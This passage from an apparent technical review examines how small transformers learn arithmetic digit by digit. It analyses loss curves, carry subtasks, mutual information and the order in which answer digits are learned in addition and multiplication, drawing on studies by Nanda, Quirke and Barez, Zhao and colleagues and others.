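Because no sum reaches 1,000, the task also lacks the extra leading digit, always 0 or 1, that models learned early in the other two studies. The highest place is the hundreds, which takes all ten values, and its most common value, 9, occurs in 19% of the problems. A model therefore has no nearly even two-way choice to learn first.

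Kruthoff saw no grokking either, even with a fixed training set. That set had about 150,000 problems, more than 200 times the 700 that Nanda and colleagues used to produce grokking, and its sums were shorter, with fewer columns to learn. When Nanda and colleagues trained models on 30% of the pairs in modular addition, they saw grokking with a modulus of 113 and immediate generalisation with a modulus of 401, because 30% of a larger table is many more examples. Grokking seems to depend on how many examples the model can learn the rule from, and the fraction of all possible problems is a poor guide to that number.

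### What exact match must have done

The three studies recorded different things:

| Study | Curves | Runs | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Total loss and loss per digit | Number not given | None |
| Quirke and Barez | Loss per digit | Several seeds, number not given | None |
| Kruthoff | Total loss, accuracy per digit, size of the weights | Six per setting, with accuracy per digit for one of them | Yes, for six runs |

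No study reports per-digit loss alongside exact-match accuracy. Kruthoff comes closest, reporting whole-answer accuracy for six one-layer runs and accuracy at each answer position for one of them, but treats the transition as a single event and gives no separate times for the digits. The definition of "accuracy" also changes between settings. In the main one-layer setting, it is the lowest of the three digit accuracies, so 90% accuracy could mean that anywhere from 70% to 90% of sums are fully correct.

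For the five-digit models, the product rule can supply the missing exact-match curve. If, in the run Nanda and colleagues plotted, the losses for the leading digit and the ten-thousands digit had fallen to near zero while the other four digits were still at chance, the total loss would have fallen from about 2.03 to 1.54, a quarter of the way to zero. Exact match would have risen from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 10,000. The drop would be clear on a plot of the total loss, but the rise in exact match would most likely not have shown up in a test of ordinary size.

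From there exact match would climb the staircase worked out earlier, reaching only about 10% before the loss on the last digit began to fall. (The steps would be smaller and more numerous if the model first learned to add a digit's column and only later to use the carry.)

With 15-digit numbers, exact match would stay flat for even more of the learning. Fourteen of the 16 loss drops, including the leading digit's, could be over while exact match was still at 1%. Because the order of the drops changed between runs, the digit that limited exact match could also differ between runs, even with the same task and architecture.

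## Carry subtasks within a single digit

Most answer digits depend on both the digits in their own column and the carry from the column to the right. A model can learn to use the column before the carry, so the loss for a single digit can fall in several steps. Quirke and Barez divided the work for each digit into three subtasks and looked for them in the loss curves of their one-layer addition model.

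### Base Add, Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9

Base Add adds the two operand digits in a column and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 7 and 9 give 6. Use Carry 1 adds 1 to that digit if the next lower column sums to 10 or more. Use Sum 9 handles a carry that passes through a column summing to 9. In 45 + 55 = 100, the hundreds place gets its 1 because the tens column sums to 9 and receives a carry from the units.

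To apply the carry rules, the model has to detect whether a column sums to 10 or more and whether it sums to exactly 9. (Quirke and Barez's text defines the second check as a sum of 0, an evident slip. Their examples and pseudocode use 9.)

Quirke argued in the hackathon paper that detecting a carry or a 9 brings no improvement until the model also uses it. Counting digit pairs shows that even using the carry doesn't help unless the model also knows the column sum. If the operand digits are uniform, a model that knows only the incoming carry still has to give every digit a probability of 10%, so its loss doesn't change. The model therefore has to learn Base Add first. After that, it could in principle learn the carry rules in any order, but the nearest column matters far more than the others. Checking the next lower column cuts the loss by about 0.62. Knowing only whether a carry enters that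 column, and not what its digits sum to, cuts it by 0.005.

### The steps a middle digit's loss should take

The numbers below come from counting digit pairs, not from any trained model. The counts are for plain output, uniformly distributed operand digits, and a digit with several columns to its right.

A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 2.303. Once it learns Base Add, only two candidates are left, the last digit of the column sum if no carry arrives and the next digit up if one does. A carry arrives about half the time, so the loss falls to about 0.69 and accuracy rises to about 50%.

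Of the 100 possible digit pairs in the next lower column, 45 sum to 10 or more, 45 sum to 8 or less, and 10 sum to 9. A model that checks this column can determine the carry in 90% of cases and has to guess when the sum is 9. Its loss is 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.069, and its accuracy is 95%, since half of the guesses are right. If it also checks the column below that one, it has to guess only when both columns sum to 9, which happens 1% of the time. Each further column divides the remaining loss by ten.

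| What the model uses | Loss on the digit | Accuracy on the digit | Whole five-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.303 | 10% | 0.0005% |
| Its own column | 0.69 | 50% | 5% |
| One column back | 0.069 | 95% | 82.6% |
| Two columns back | 0.007 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Three columns back | 0.0007 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes random problems, the same stage of learning on every digit, and a model that outputs "no carry" whenever it can't determine whether there is one. With Base Add alone, such a model gets a sum right only if no digit position produces a carry.

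Quirke and Barez predict that discovering Base Add reduces the loss by 50% and discovering Use Sum 9 reduces it by 5%, but these figures describe accuracy. They come from Quirke's estimate that Base Add gives 50% accuracy on a digit, Use Carry 1 adds 45 points and Use Sum 9 adds the last 5. The three rules remove about 70%, 27% and 3% of the starting loss. Quirke expected the Use Sum 9 step to be too small to see as a separate loss drop, and a 3% drop would be easy to miss on a linear plot. The 5 points from Use Sum 9 also combine several steps, because they cover cascades of every length.

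Lower digits need fewer carry checks. The tens digit has only one column below it, so it needs one check, and the hundreds digit needs two. The leading digit of the sum has no column of its own, so it needs only the carry rules. Its loss starts at 0.693, the level the other digits reach after learning Base Add.

Some large language models seem to stop at the 95% step. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) attribute the arithmetic errors of the models they tested to a rule that looks ahead by only one digit. The rule works fairly well for adding two numbers but breaks down for more than two, where carries are more complicated. They found that the models fail exactly where a carry cascades further than the rule looks ahead.

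### Reversed output has fewer steps

With reversed output, the operands of the next lower column and the digit already written there always determine the carry, so after Base Add the model needs at most two more improvements. It can learn to check the operands of the next lower column, which reduces the loss to 0.069, and then to check the written digit when those operands sum to 9, which reduces the loss to zero. Longer carry cascades require no further improvements. The model could also learn to use the written digit first. A column produces a carry 95% of the time when its written digit is 0 and 5% of the time when it is 9. Using the written digit without the operands would give a loss of about 0.50 and an accuracy of 75%.

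The appendix of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) includes a model trained on reversed sums of numbers with up to four digits. The model attends mainly to the relevant operand digits and, less strongly, to the preceding ones. This is consistent with a procedure that uses one column and its neighbour, but an attention map shows only where a model attends, not what it computes. The model still learned abruptly, so reversing the output doesn't guarantee a gradual learning curve.

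### Loss curves split by subtask

Quirke and Barez sorted their training data into three groups, according to whether an answer needed Base Add alone, Use Carry 1 as well, or Use Sum 9 as well. The groups made up 61%, 33% and 6% of the data, which included extra cascades. Quirke and Barez describe the groups as types of question, but the percentages look like shares of digits. In random five-digit sums, 61% of the digits in the five operand places receive no carry, but only 5% of the sums contain no carry.

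They then plotted the loss of each group separately. For the thousands digit, the Base Add and Use Carry 1 curves start at the same high loss, then fall quickly, with Base Add falling faster, and finally decline slowly. Quirke and Barez suggest that these three phases correspond to memorisation, algorithm discovery and cleanup. Memorisation is an odd name for the first phase, since the training problems almost never repeated and the loss was still high.

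The arithmetic above doesn't quite support their interpretation of the lag, which is that Base Add must be accurate before Use Carry 1 can be. Even when a digit receives no carry, the model has to know that none is coming. A model that has learned Base Add but nothing about carries does best by splitting its probability evenly between the two candidates. That gives a loss of 0.69 on both groups, so the two curves should fall together.

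For Base Add to lead, the model must favour the no-carry answer before it can detect carries reliably. Suppose it gives that answer 70% probability. Its loss is then 0.36 on digits without a carry and 1.20 on digits with one. The average, 0.78, is worse than the 0.69 from an even split, so training should push against the preference. Base Add may lead because the network learns the carry as a correction to a column sum it already outputs, but the curves can't confirm this.

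The trained model gives better evidence that the rules are separate. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average. For two of the three heads, this raised the loss on Base Add questions only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.08. For the third, the loss rose to 3.7 (4.7 in a similar test in the appendix). Both of these losses are well above the chance level of 2.303, so without that head the model was confidently wrong. Base Add therefore depends mainly on one head, while the other two bring in information about lower columns.

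The Use Sum 9 curve is much noisier than the others. It mixes simple cases such as 45 + 55, where the model had a low loss, with cascades such as 445 + 555, where it had a high loss. Use Sum 9 cases make up 6% of a batch of 64, so each point averages about four examples, and one or two cascades can move it a lot. A smooth third step would be hard to see in this curve even if the model had taken one.

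Quirke and Barez's table of final losses by group has the opposite order, with Use Sum 9 lowest, below 0.001, and Base Add highest, at 0.021. They call the values "not very informative" because the groups differ so much in size. If they measured the losses on a few small batches, there may have been hardly any cascades for the model to get wrong.

### The units digit and the highest operand column

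The units digit never receives a carry, so it needs only Base Add, and its loss should fall once, from 2.303 to near zero. Quirke and Barez found that once the model discovers the rule, the loss on this digit quickly becomes the lowest and least noisy. The arithmetic determines how many times a digit's loss drops but not when, so the model can still learn the units digit after digits whose loss drops more than once.

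Quirke and Barez found lower loss on the ten-thousands digit, the highest operand column, in every subtask. They attribute part of the difference to this digit having only simple cases and no cascades. That seems to conflict with their own example, 99999 + 00001, where a carry travels from the units column to the ten-thousands column. They also acknowledge that the absence of cascades wouldn't explain the differences in Base Add and Use Carry 1.

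With plain output, the ten-thousands digit is easier to predict because the model sees the correct leading digit first during training. A leading 1 means that the highest column, including its carry, added up to at least 10. The next digit is then more likely to be low, with 0 in 19% of cases and 9 in only 1%. A leading 0 reverses these odds. A model that has learned only these frequencies has a loss of 2.11 and an accuracy of 19% on this digit, compared with 2.303 and 10% for uniform guessing.

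The leading digit also helps later. If the highest column sums to 9, the ten-thousands digit must be 9 after a leading 0 and 0 after a leading 1, so the model doesn't need to check for a carry. This takes another 10% off the loss at each later step. The model could get similar information for the lower places, but less conveniently, because it would have to compare the digit it just wrote with the sum of that digit's column. The advantage explains why the loss on the ten-thousands digit could start lower and stay lower. It is unclear whether the advantage is large enough to explain the whole gap, because Quirke and Barez show the gap only as plotted curves.

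### How far two and three layers get

In the one-layer model, each of the three heads attends to one column. For the thousands digit, the model combines the thousands, hundreds and tens columns, so it uses information from two columns back. It should fail whenever a carry enters two or more consecutive columns that each sum to 9. In a random five-digit sum, such a carry can start in three places, each with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, for a total of 1.35% of sums.

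Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tested a one-layer, three-head model on a million five-digit questions and counted 12,621 wrong answers, or 1.26%. If the questions were random, the model had stopped almost exactly where the arithmetic says it should. (Their illustration of the failure, 555 + 446 answered as 0901, doesn't fit. A model that looks two columns back gets that hundreds digit right. One that looked only one column back would get about 17% of random five-digit sums wrong.)

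Several changes failed to get past this limit. Adding more cascades to the training data sped up training but did not lower the loss, according to the appendix on the search for a better model shape. (According to another appendix, the extra cascades did lower the loss.) Adding heads to the single layer didn't help, and neither did a longer question format that gave the model extra prediction steps before the first answer digit. The smallest model that significantly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads.

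A two-layer, five-digit model made no errors on a million questions after 15,000 training steps, with a training loss of 0.000000016. A model that checked only four columns back would make about 45 errors on a million random questions, so this one almost certainly checked all five. Longer sums took longer to learn. The 13-digit model made one error after 50,000 steps, the 14-digit model made 199 after 60,000, and the 15-digit model made ten after 80,000. Of the 46 models in the study, which also covers subtraction, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million.

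For long numbers, a model can meet that standard without handling long carry cascades. On random 15-digit sums, a model that checked only six columns back would make about four errors in a million and would pass. The better evidence that the models handle long cascades is that Quirke and colleagues tested them directly, with sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448. They also found that the models classify each column as certain to produce a carry, certain not to, or undecided because its digits sum to 9. The models then combine these labels, using lower columns to settle the undecided ones.

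Quirke and colleagues' evidence about when models learn the subtasks is indirect, because it comes from final weights and not from checkpoints. In one trained model, the heads that work on the hundreds digit calculate the carry from the tens column, although an earlier part of the network already holds a more accurate value that takes the units into account. The heads use the stored value only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues plausibly infer that the model learned the one-column rule early, for 90% accuracy, and later learned to correct it with the stored value. The 90% is the share of cases in which one column determines the carry, and guessing on the rest would bring accuracy to about 95%.

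In *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* (2026), Carlsmith uses a MATLAB script to train a small GPT on addition and test it on held-out problems sorted by their longest chain of carries. The model learns single carries first, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest chains in the training range. Some runs stall partway, and the random seed can greatly affect when the jump in accuracy happens, or whether it happens at all. Carlsmith presents the script as a demonstration and attempts no statistics, so it supports this order of learning but doesn't show how often the order holds.

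The script also lets users change the number base. In base *b*, one in every *b* digit pairs sums to *b* − 1, the value that passes an incoming carry to the next column. Each additional column the model checks therefore divides the remaining loss by *b*. In binary the loss only halves each time, so there are more noticeable steps than in decimal, while in hexadecimal there are fewer. Carlsmith reports that the learning curves differ between bases but does not measure these steps.

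### Late jumps on tests full of cascades

A model that gets a digit right 95% of the time can still fail on every problem where a carry reaches that digit through a column summing to 9, if it defaults to no carry when the carry is uncertain. On most plots, that digit looks learned. Learning to look two columns back raises exact match on random five-digit sums from 82.6% to 98.7%, which leaves little more than one percentage point to gain. On a test of only longer carry cascades, exact match can still be zero.

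A test could consist entirely of sums like 99999 + 00001, in which a carry starts in the units and passes through four columns that sum to 9. A model that checks four columns back gets the leading digit wrong on every one, although it gets 99.995% of random sums right. If it then learns to check the fifth column, its score on this test goes from 0% to 100%, while its total loss on random problems falls by about 0.00001.

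Part of this jump comes from the scoring threshold. Before the last step, a well-calibrated model would give the correct leading digit a probability of 0.45 on these problems, because a random units column produces a carry 45% of the time. The loss on that digit would be 0.80, much lower than if the model were confidently wrong. Raising the probability to just over 0.5 would make every answer correct under greedy decoding. The change from 0.45 to nearly 1 is still real learning, and it would be visible in the loss on the cascade problems.

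Cascades are also rare enough in random data to make the last steps slow to learn. In a batch of 64 problems, the column just below a given middle digit sums to 9 about six times. The two columns below the digit both sum to 9 about twice in every three batches, and the three columns below it all sum to 9 about once in every 16 batches. Quirke and colleagues group five-digit questions by how many columns a carry has to cascade through, and give a frequency of about 2% for the hardest class. But 2% is the share of random sums in which all five columns sum to 10 or more. Their example of the class, 11111 + 88889 = 100000, has a carry passing through four columns that sum to 9, which happens in about 45 random sums in a million.

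Adding cascades to the training set gives the model more chances to learn these steps. The skewed multiplication data of Satariyan and colleagues include many problems at every carry count, from zero to seven columns receiving a carry. Scoring each cascade length separately, as Carlsmith's script does, shows which steps a model has not yet learned.

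## Which digits are learned first, in addition and in multiplication

Schoolbook addition starts from the units, but transformers can learn the digits in the opposite order. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, and measured its error rate on every answer digit during training. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units.

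The units digit is learned last, although by schoolbook standards it is the easiest. It depends on only four operand digits and never receives a carry. The hundreds digit depends on four operand digits and an incoming carry of up to 3. A model that can add the hundreds column but can't use the lower columns has to guess that carry, and gets the digit right only about 46% of the time.

### Leading digit first, even in reversed output

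Zhao and colleagues found that the model learned the digits from the thousands down even when it wrote its output in reverse. Reversed output ought to favour the schoolbook order, since the model writes the units digit first and can use each written digit to work out the next carry. The model also took longer overall to learn than with plain output, and its error rates fell more sharply.

The thousands digit can be learned first even when the model writes it last. In training, the model sees the correct lower digits before it predicts the thousands digit, so the possible totals are exactly 1,000 apart, and an estimate of the sum that is off by less than 500 is enough to choose between them. The estimate has to be within 50 for the hundreds digit and within 5 for the tens digit. It has to be exact for the units digit, because the model predicts that digit before seeing any other part of the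 answer. A model whose estimate of the sum slowly improves would therefore learn the digits in order from the leading digit to the units digit.

The narrowing errors of Zhao and colleagues' reversed-output model fit this argument, though they don't make it themselves. The axis of their error plot spans ±800 for steps 1,000 to 1,800, ±100 for steps 8,000 to 12,000, and ±20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000.

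### What changed the order and what didn't

Zhao and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with many changes to the set-up.

| Change | What the model learned, and when |
|---|---|
| Two other random seeds | Leading digit down |
| Answer digits in two scrambled orders | Leading digit down |
| Digits reversed inside each operand | Leading digit down |
| Examples joined together and cut at random points | Leading digit down |
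| Two operands instead of four | Leading digit down |
| 20 million or 100 million parameters | Leading digit down, but more slowly |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model | Leading digit down, not yet perfect after 200,000 steps |
| Two other position encodings | Thousands, hundreds, tens; units not learned in over 2 million steps |
| Attention in both directions | Higher digits first, but the units digit later overtook the tens |
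| Scratchpad with digits grouped by place | Leading digit down, in about 10,000 steps |
| Scratchpad that also gives the column sums | Leading digit first, then the other three almost together, in about 1,000 steps |

Pythia-1B has about a billion parameters and had already been trained on a large body of general text. It got none of the sums right before fine-tuning, so pretraining had not given it a working procedure for this task. Pretraining also didn't change the order in which it learned the digits.

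The main experiment used absolute position encodings, which give the network each token's place in the sequence. The two alternatives, rotary embeddings and T5-style biases, use the distances between tokens instead, and with both, the model's error on the units digit stayed high throughout. If that digit stays at chance, exact match can't exceed 10%, even when the other three digits are always correct.

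Only one variant, which used encoder-only next-token prediction, broke the strict order from the highest digit to the lowest. It still tended to start with the highest digits. In this variant, all the tokens of the question and the answer so far attend to one another, whereas in an ordinary next-token model each token attends only to those before it. The variant also recomputes everything for each new digit. With reversed output, the thousands and hundreds digits improved first while the tens and units stayed near 90% error. The tens digit then started to improve before the units digit, but the units digit had the lower error later in training.

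The scratchpads, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, help explain why the lower digits are learned slowly. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, the shorter format writes 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3) before the answer, 2219. The longer format also writes the column sums, 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19). With the column sums written out, training took about 1,000 steps instead of roughly 60,000, and the long wait between learning the hundreds digit and the units digit almost disappeared. Most of the delay on the lower digits therefore seems to come from learning to add four digits at once, rather than from combining the column sums.

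### How much one digit tells about another

Zhao and colleagues explain the order through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. They took the idea of applying it digit by digit from *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers. The definition is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where H is the entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. Mutual information is usually in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 on the loss scale used so far. It is zero when knowing X leaves the odds on Y unchanged.

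For example, 45 of the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers have a tens digit of 1. If the first number is 9, the tens digit is 1 in nine cases out of ten, and if the first number is 0, it is never 1. On average, knowing the first number removes 0.28 of the 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the tens digit.

Knowing only the first number in an addition does not help predict the units digit of the answer. If the first number is 9, the units digit goes through 9, 0, 1 and so on up to 8 as the second number goes from 0 to 9, so all ten digits are still equally likely.

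If the leading digit is 0, there was no carry. In that case, when the first number is 9, the second must be 0 and the units digit is 9. When the first number is 5, the second is at most 4 and the units digit is between 5 and 9. With a carry, the units digit is always smaller than the first number. The first number alone provides no information about the units digit, but it provides 0.42 bits once the carry is known.

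For sums of four three-digit numbers, Zhao and colleagues prove that no single operand digit provides any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer. The thousands digit is different, because a large hundreds digit in one operand makes a large total more likely. The sum reaches 2,000 in about 19% of problems when that operand digit is 0 and in about 81% when it is 9. (Their proof also shows that an operand's tens and units digits provide some information about the thousands digit. It is very little: going from 0 to 9 raises the chance of reaching 2,000 by about 6 points for the tens digit and 0.6 for the units digit.)

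They also prove that an operand digit does become informative about the answer digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known. That leads to a learning order in four steps:

1. The model picks up the link between the operands' hundreds digits and the thousands digit of the answer, the only strong signal that a single digit provides.
2. The thousands digit is itself the carry out of the hundreds column. Once the model represents it, the hundreds digits of the operands become informative about the hundreds digit of the answer.
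3. To get the hundreds digit fully right, the model has to work out the carry from the tens column. With that carry represented, the operands' tens digits become informative in turn.
4. The tens digit then depends on the carry from the units column, which makes the units digit learnable last.

The model can't read the carry straight off the answer, because the next higher digit of the answer combines the carry with the sum of its own column, and the model has to separate the two. As a result, given only that higher digit, an operand digit still provides no information about the tens or units digit.

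Zhao and colleagues checked the account by calculating the mutual information between the operand digits and the model's predictions during training. Each sharp fall in the training loss came as the mutual information for one answer digit rose to its level in the data. They got the same pattern in a second run that used the exact carry, including any carry passed up from lower columns, instead of an approximate one. But this match is nearly automatic, because the mutual information is zero when a model guesses blindly and has to equal the data's once the model predicts the digit correctly. The curves therefore show clearly when the model learned each digit but give little evidence of why.

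The theorem also leaves a gap, because it concerns one operand digit at a time. The four units digits together determine the units digit of the answer, but any three of them give no information about it. The account therefore needs the assumption that training finds signals from single digits much more easily than a rule that needs all four. This is plausible, and the best support for it comes from experiments that interfered with the higher digits.

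### Randomising a digit or removing its loss

If a model can learn lower digits only after higher ones, then keeping it from learning a higher digit should also keep it from learning the digits below. Zhao and colleagues interfered with single digits in two ways. In some runs they replaced one digit of every training answer with a random digit. In others they kept the correct answers but set the loss on one digit to zero, so the model received no training signal for it.

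| Digit and change | Plain output | Reversed output |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands, random | No lower digit learned | No lower digit learned |
| Hundreds, random | Tens and units learned, about five times more slowly | Tens error stays above 20%, units not learned |
| Tens, random | Not reported | Units, hundreds and thousands learned |
| Units, random | Not reported | All higher digits learned |
| Thousands, loss removed | Not reported | Other three digits stay near 90% error |
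| Hundreds, loss removed | Not reported | Tens and units stay near 90% error, thousands partly learned |

One objection to the runs with random digits is that a random target gives the model an error it can never eliminate, and the resulting noise might slow all its learning. With plain output, a random thousands digit also removes useful information, because the model normally has the correct thousands digit as input when it predicts the rest.

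Removing the loss on the thousands digit avoids both problems. The targets are correct, so there is no noise. With reversed output, the thousands digit comes last, so the model never sees it while predicting the others. The only change is that the network no longer gets training on the thousands digit, yet the error on the lower three digits stayed near 90% over 800,000 steps. Learning the thousands digit must therefore build something the network needs to predict the lower digits. The experiment can't identify what that is, but it could be the carry, as Zhao and colleagues propose, or a rough estimate of the total.

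In the run without a loss on the hundreds digit, the thousands digit improved but kept a substantial error. This is likely because the model writes the hundreds digit before the thousands digit and was not trained to write it correctly, so it relies on a bad hundreds digit when it predicts the thousands digit.

The result with the random tens digit is harder to fit into this account. On a strict reading, the model shouldn't learn the units digit until it has learned the tens digit, but it learned the units digit anyway. The hundreds digit still provides some signal, because the carry from the units column changes it in about 13.5% of problems by pushing the tens column up to or past a multiple of ten. But the carry from the tens column changes the thousands digit about as often, and when the hundreds digit was random, that wasn't enough for the model to learn the tens and units digits properly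 in reversed output. So the dependence of each digit on the one above it is strong at the top and less reliable further down. Zhao and colleagues don't report error bars over several seeds, so some of the differences between these runs may also be due to chance.

### Semi-independent digits and changing orders

The dependence between digits seems to contradict the earlier work on adding two numbers. Quirke and Barez described digits as semi-independent, and Nanda and Lieberum saw the order in which the digits were learned change from run to run.

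Both of those models tended to learn the highest places first, and the leading digit also came first in the 2025 study of loss plateaus. The studies differ on whether the lower digits can be learned only after the higher ones, and their set-ups differ in at least four ways that could affect the result.

**Number of operands.** A column has 100 possible digit combinations with two operands and 10,000 with four, and with four the model has to use all four digits together before it gains anything. A model could plausibly learn a column of two digits unaided but need help from the higher digits to learn a column of four. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on two operands, and these too learned the digits from the leading one down, with either output order. The number of operands therefore doesn't explain the learning order, but it could explain the dependence on higher digits, since they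 ran the experiments with spoiled digits only on sums of four numbers.

Reversing the output or the operands, or scrambling the answer digits, didn't change the order in which the digits were learned, so format is a weak explanation for that order. How the model receives the digits can still matter a lot, though, since models with other position encodings failed to learn the units digit.

Zhao and colleagues trained on a fixed set of a million problems, repeating it about every 2,000 steps with batches of 512. Nanda and colleagues generated new problems for every batch, and Quirke and Barez added carry cascades to their training data. No experiment has compared these choices while keeping everything else the same.

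Zhao and colleagues found that a larger version of their six-layer model learned the digits in the same order. They didn't try a smaller version, and the two earlier models had only one layer each.

Longer answers also give small differences between runs more chances to change the order in which digits are learned. Sums of three-digit numbers have only two places, the hundreds and the tens, that combine a column with an incoming carry. Sums of five-digit numbers have four, all of nearly the same difficulty.

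In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 100,000 sums of two numbers with reversed output. It had the same number of layers, attention heads and embedding dimensions as the model of Zhao and colleagues. In the first experiment, at least one operand had four digits, and the model learned the two highest places first (the thousands digit and the leading digit above it), then the lower ones. A model trained on five-digit operands also learned its two highest places first. When the training data mixed the two lengths, the model learned its three highest places first.

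The evidence for this order is less clear than it looks. Xu and colleagues tracked each place with R², a score that reaches 1 for a perfect fit. R² treats the digit as a number, so a guess of 4 for a true 5 gets most of the credit. Elsewhere in their appendix, they write that the two highest places were "the last to be learned during the training process". Both statements can be true if these places started to improve first and finished last. The training data contained no problems in which both operands had a 0 in the highest place, and the model could well take longest to get those right. The paper doesn't reconcile the two statements.

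Xu and colleagues also found a correlation of about zero between the R² scores of different digits, and concluded that progress on one digit has little effect on the others. This result fits semi-independent learning, but it could also come from a strict sequence, because two digits' scores rarely move at the same time if the model finishes one digit before it starts the next. Removing the loss on one digit, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the others depend on it. Until someone runs that test on two operands, the most plausible reading is that a model adding two numbers tends to learn the highest digit first but can learn the lower digits in more than one order.

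### Multiplying by a one-digit number

In multiplication, models learn the units digit early, instead of last as in addition. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 100,000 examples of multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the answer's digits in order from the highest place down, while also improving early on the units digit. The pattern was the same whether the models wrote the digits in plain order, reversed order or either of two scrambled orders, and it also held for numbers of up to 50 digits.

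Mutual information may explain the difference from addition. One operand digit provides no information about the units digit of a sum, but it does provide some about the units digit of a product. If the multiplier is 0, the units digit is 0. If it is 5, the units digit is 0 or 5, and if it is even, the units digit is even. Knowing only the multiplier reduces the lowest possible loss on the units digit from 2.10 to 1.63. The model also needs only two operand digits to determine the units digit of a product, compared with four for the sums of four numbers.

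The front that moves down from the top calls for some caution. The longer factor's length was spread evenly from 1 to 40 digits, so most products are much shorter than the maximum. If Zhao and colleagues scored products as they scored sums, filling missing places on the left with zeros, then the highest place contains a 0 in more than 98% of problems. A model would get that place right almost every time just by writing answers of roughly the right length, and the next few places would be nearly as easy.

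A task with numbers of fixed length avoids this problem. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to multiply five-digit numbers by one-digit numbers and plotted the loss on each of the six answer digits. The loss fell much faster and with less noise on the units digit and the leading digit than on the four digits in between, which had similar curves. Qiu and colleagues point out that the units digit needs no carry and the leading digit is only a carry, while each digit in between has to add a carry to a product and pass on a new carry.

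Part of the leading digit's advantage again comes from its lower loss at chance. When the factors are random, the product's leading digit is 0 in about 38% of problems, so a model that knows only how often each digit occurs there has a loss of about 1.79, compared with almost 2.3 for a middle digit. This difference is much smaller than in a sum of two numbers, and is unlikely to explain the leading digit's whole advantage.

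Qiu and colleagues also split the loss by subtask, as Quirke and Barez had done for addition. The model first learned to multiply two digits when the product produces no carry. It then learned products that do produce a carry, together with the carry itself. The loss on using a carry plateaued until the model could calculate carries accurately. The loss on digits that both use a carry and pass one on fell last and was the noisiest. The model did well on easy cases, where the multiplier was 0 or 1, and badly on cascading carries such as those in 47134 × 9 = 424206.

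Attention maps suggested why. With plain output and three attention heads, the model attended to three neighbouring digits of the longer factor for each answer digit, but a cascade requires at least four. Reversing the output raised accuracy from 89.8% to 99.3% with three heads, and from 91.1% to 100% with five, because the model could then use the lower digits it had already written to compute each new one. Like Quirke and Barez, Qiu and colleagues describe the digits as learned semi-independently, and they repeated that description in 2026 for the same kind of product. In neither paper did Qiu and colleagues test this by corrupting one digit and checking the effect on the others.

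### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

When both factors have several digits, the middle digits of the answer can stay wrong indefinitely, as they did in the two-layer model that Bai and colleagues trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Both the factors and the answer were written with the units digit first.

The table shows how many products of two operand digits belong to each column, how many can affect that column's answer digit, including through carries, and when the model learned that digit.

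| Place | Products in the column | Products that can affect the digit | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 | Early |
| Tens | 2 | 3 | Early |
| Hundreds | 3 | 6 | Later |
| Thousands | 4 | 10 | No |
| Ten-thousands | 3 | 13 | No |
| Hundred-thousands | 2 | 15 | No |
| Millions | 1 | 16 | No |
| Ten-millions (leading) | 0 | 16 | Early |

From the units to the thousands, a digit that depends on more products is harder to learn. The leading digit depends on all 16 products, but the model learned it early. As in the reversed sums, the model predicts this digit last and sees the correct lower digits in training. Once the millions digit is known, the possible products are about ten million apart, so a rough estimate from the first digits of the two factors is usually enough to choose the right one. An early drop in the loss on the leading digit therefore doesn't mean that the model can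 multiply, or that it would write that digit correctly after getting lower digits wrong.

On average, the model did far better than chance on the digits marked "No" in the table. It got about 81% of all digits right, so even if it got the four easier digits right every time, it must have averaged at least 62% on the four difficult ones. Exact match was about 1%, which hid both this progress and the digits the model had mastered.

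Bai and colleagues also measured the gradient from each digit's loss, which is the signal that changes the weights. The easy digits produced large gradients for the first few steps, and these shrank to almost nothing once their losses were near zero. For the rest of training, almost all of the signal came from the unlearned digits, but their losses still levelled off. A model with 12 layers and eight heads followed the same pattern, so a larger network didn't help in this set-up.

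Two changes to the training got models to learn the middle digits. In one, the model first trains with the intermediate steps written out, and these are removed a few at a time until only the question and answer remain. A two-layer model trained this way reached 100% exact match. In the other, the model gets an extra loss for predicting the running total behind each answer digit. Like the model that failed, this one learned the units, tens and leading digits first, but it then learned the middle digits too. Early in training, the two runs would have been hard to tell apart by digit order or exact match, and only the losses on the middle digits eventually separated them.

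Other set-ups have got further without written steps. Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on a mixture of factors with up to two, three and four digits. It got 80.5% of the test products right when the longer factor had four digits, though the second factor would have been shorter in some of those problems. Satariyan and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit factors, and found that adding separators made the carries learnable. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of digits, and reports that 321 parameters are enough when the network works on a two-dimensional grid of digit products.

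## Why a digit's loss drops suddenly, and why the total loss can look smooth

The loss on a single digit can stay flat for a long stretch of training and then fall quickly, even though every small improvement in the prediction lowers cross-entropy. In their 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum proposed an explanation that would apply to any skill a network builds out of several parts. They called it speculative, probably incomplete and possibly entirely wrong.

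### Parts that are useful only together

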